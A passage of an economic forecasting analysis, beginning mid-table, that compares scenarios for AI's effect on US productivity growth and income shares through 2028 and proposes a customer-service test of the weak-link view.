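| Weak links (Jones and Tonetti's historical path) | About 2% | Share falls on tasks that AI took over early, even if the total rises | Rises in jobs that AI does in part, falls in jobs that it does entirely |
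| Fast adoption (Goldman Sachs) | About 3.5%, if most firms use AI widely by then | Rises as firms automate more functions | Rises roughly with productivity |
| Explosive growth | Above 4%, or clearly speeding up | Passes computers' peak share and keeps rising | Lags far behind output |

Computers' share of income peaked at 4.3 per cent. AI GDP would have to grow about 80 per cent a year from 2025 to reach that share of the American economy in 2028. It grew about 145 per cent a year in 2024 and 2025, so the chance of reaching 4.3 per cent is about even. Reaching it would count against the view that AI's economic effects will be small, but would not by itself refute the weak-links argument, because AI GDP can rise while AI spreads to new tasks.

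Productivity growth averaging more than 4 per cent over 2027 and 2028 would be hard to explain without a large AI effect. The chance of growth that fast is perhaps one in fifteen. Growth near 2 per cent would be strong evidence against forecasts that the boom will be well under way by 2028, but only slight evidence against forecasts that it will start in the 2030s.

The small-effects and weak-link camps expect the same productivity figures, so evidence on σ has to come from individual tasks. Answering routine customer messages is a good candidate because many firms automated it early. The weak-link view implies that firms that had automated it by 2025 will spend a smaller share of their customer-service budgets on it in 2028 than in 2026, even if they answer more messages. This prediction has perhaps a two in three chance of being right, since customers have a limited number of questions.
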